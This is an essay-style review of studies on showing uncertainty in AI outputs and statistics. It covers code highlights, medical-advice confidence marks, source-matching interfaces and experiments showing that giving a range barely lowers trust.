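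HiLDe combines highlights with alternatives and explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the highlights. The alternatives may well have mattered more, because a programmer who didn't know of a safer function could choose it from the list. The alternatives also had limits, since many HiLDe users chose one that partly fixed a flaw in the way programs open files, but none fixed that flaw fully.

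It is unclear how HiLDe affected trust. The paper reports that people trusted AI code more after using it, but its published trust averages are 3.39 with HiLDe and 3.72 without, which suggests the opposite.

### Marks on medical advice

Marks of doubt can also make people less careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, but the marks differed between groups.

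| Marks of doubt | Effect compared with no marks |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A diagram of the argument, with a score for each claim | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of other sources |
| Shading on improbable words | More agreement with the AI |

The shading raised agreement even though the AI was no more accurate, so these marks of doubt seem to have created something close to unearned authority. Perhaps the unshaded words looked certain by comparison. People who saw the diagram didn't agree with the AI more often, but they did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the sources provided. They seem to have relied on the scores instead.

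None of the marks reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were too hard for people without medical training. The researchers calculated the scores differently for each group, so the experiment compares three complete designs, not just three levels of detail. They deliberately kept poor scores because current models often produce them.

The results were better in the trial of 72 physicians. Those who saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy and a traffic light beside each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Three of the six cases had planted errors, and if the marks made a difference only in those three, the gain there was about 15 points.

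The quality of the ratings may explain much of the contrast. Three other models rated the advice, whereas the shading showed only how low a probability GPT-4o-mini assigned to its own words. A physician who sees a red light also has the training to make another diagnosis. But the trial tested the reminder and the traffic lights together, so it doesn't show whether either would have worked alone.

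### What people do with confidence scores and sources

In the largest recent test of confidence marks, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers had a confidence label, a percentage or a note about sources, while others had no mark. The marks had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people considered the chatbot. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

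A reader who knows the right answer doesn't need a confidence score, so this doesn't mean the marks failed. The small effects before readers knew the right answer matter more, but Warren and colleagues measured opinions, which may not match what people would have done with the answers.

Interviews with eight users suggest one reason the effects were small. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. An interface could avoid some of this confusion by replacing "80% confidence" with "about 80 of 100 answers with this score are right", if someone had measured that rate.

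In a survey of 1,000 American users, people who verified AI answers mostly looked for outside information or inspected the sources, and used the AI's stated confidence less. That favours a source column over a confidence column in a table, though people may just be used to sources.

*PaperTrail* tests more directly whether people act on such information. Its interface matches an AI's claims with evidence and marks those that have no support. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used it to edit an AI's draft about papers on Mars exploration. They also edited another draft with an ordinary interface, which linked the answers to quotations from the papers.

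| *PaperTrail* experiment | Ordinary interface | Claims matched with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept, and found no significant difference. Besides the lack of time, they suggest two possible explanations. The detailed evidence might have made the system as a whole seem more trustworthy, even as it made people more suspicious of the AI. Or it might have reassured some participants and worried others, so the effects cancelled out.

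The measure is another possible reason. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and changes nothing gets the same score as someone who submits the draft unread. Deleting one false sentence barely changes the score, although it may be the most valuable edit. People didn't rewrite more, but the experiment can't show whether they accepted more or fewer errors.

The lower usability score supports the objection that marks clutter an artifact. Participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown, but their comments suggest that it made the interface crowded. The programmers who complained of too many highlights had the same problem. HiLDe reduces clutter by marking only the choices that matter, but this makes any omission more serious, because readers may assume that anything unmarked is safe.

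### What admitting doubt costs the author

Professional charts rarely show uncertainty. Hullman examined 612 visualisations that news outlets, research institutes and statistical agencies published in February 2019. Readers would have drawn conclusions about a wider population or trend from 449 of them, but only 14 of those (3%) showed uncertainty visually. A model trained to draw charts from examples like these would learn to leave out error bars.

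Hullman also surveyed 90 people who make charts for others. Nearly half had planned or tried to show uncertainty in a chart during the previous year but left it out. The most common reasons were:

- They didn't want to confuse or overwhelm viewers (62%).
- They had no access to information about the uncertainty (47%).
- They didn't know how to calculate it (26%).
- They didn't want to make the data seem questionable (17%).

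The respondents came through Twitter posts and probably care about uncertainty more than most people, so the percentages are only a rough guide. In the interviews, the worry about credibility was more common than you would expect from the 17% figure. One journalist joked that "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite".

Experiments suggest that authors worry too much about losing credibility when they mark doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues gave 4,249 people short texts with figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some texts had only the figure, while others added a range or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The researchers combined four experiments and measured the loss of trust in standard deviations.

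| Addition to the figure | Loss of trust in the figure | Loss of trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| A sentence with no numbers | 0.55 | 0.21 |

A range barely affected trust in the figure and had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vaguer sentence lowered trust more. The researchers then tried a range in a real BBC News article, which reported an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among 1,531 readers who answered questions, the range had no significant effect on trust in the rate or the statisticians.

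*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Adding a range to a figure about COVID-19 lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A sentence that expressed the uncertainty in words, without numbers, lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

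Averages can hide opposite reactions, though. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25 to 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. All these experiments concerned official or scientific figures, and people may react differently when an AI marks its own output as uncertain, especially if they expected software to be exact.

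Readers should trust a figure somewhat less if it is uncertain. An author should worry more about losing trust as a source, and the experiments suggest that giving a range carries little risk of that. But the same results support the objection that readers ignore marks of doubt. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the uncertainty in a message, people considered the figure about equally uncertain. Adding only the word "estimated" made no difference. In a second experiment by Kerr and colleagues, on daily deaths from COVID-19 in the UK, people considered a figure with a range no more uncertain than one without.

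A range can therefore protect an author's reputation without making readers much more careful. It may be enough for a reader who wants to calculate with it, but probably not for one who should check the figure before copying it.

Authors also worry that giving a range creates false precision, since it implies that somebody has measured the uncertainty. One designer told Hullman, "if I put a number on it, what if I'm wrong?" Hullman notes that no author mentioned that a figure with no range might look even more precise. The worry is still reasonable for AI models, because a model can generate a baseless range as easily as a baseless figure.

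A model that can't calculate a range could admit doubt without numbers, but in these experiments that form reduced trust the most. It could also state what it hasn't checked, as the engineer did. "Code not seen" needs no invented number and is more specific than "this could be wrong". Kerr and colleagues call doubt about the underlying evidence "indirect" uncertainty. Their experiments, like those of van der Bles and colleagues, tested doubt about the figure itself, so they don't show how readers would respond to a table that listed what nobody had checked for each entry.
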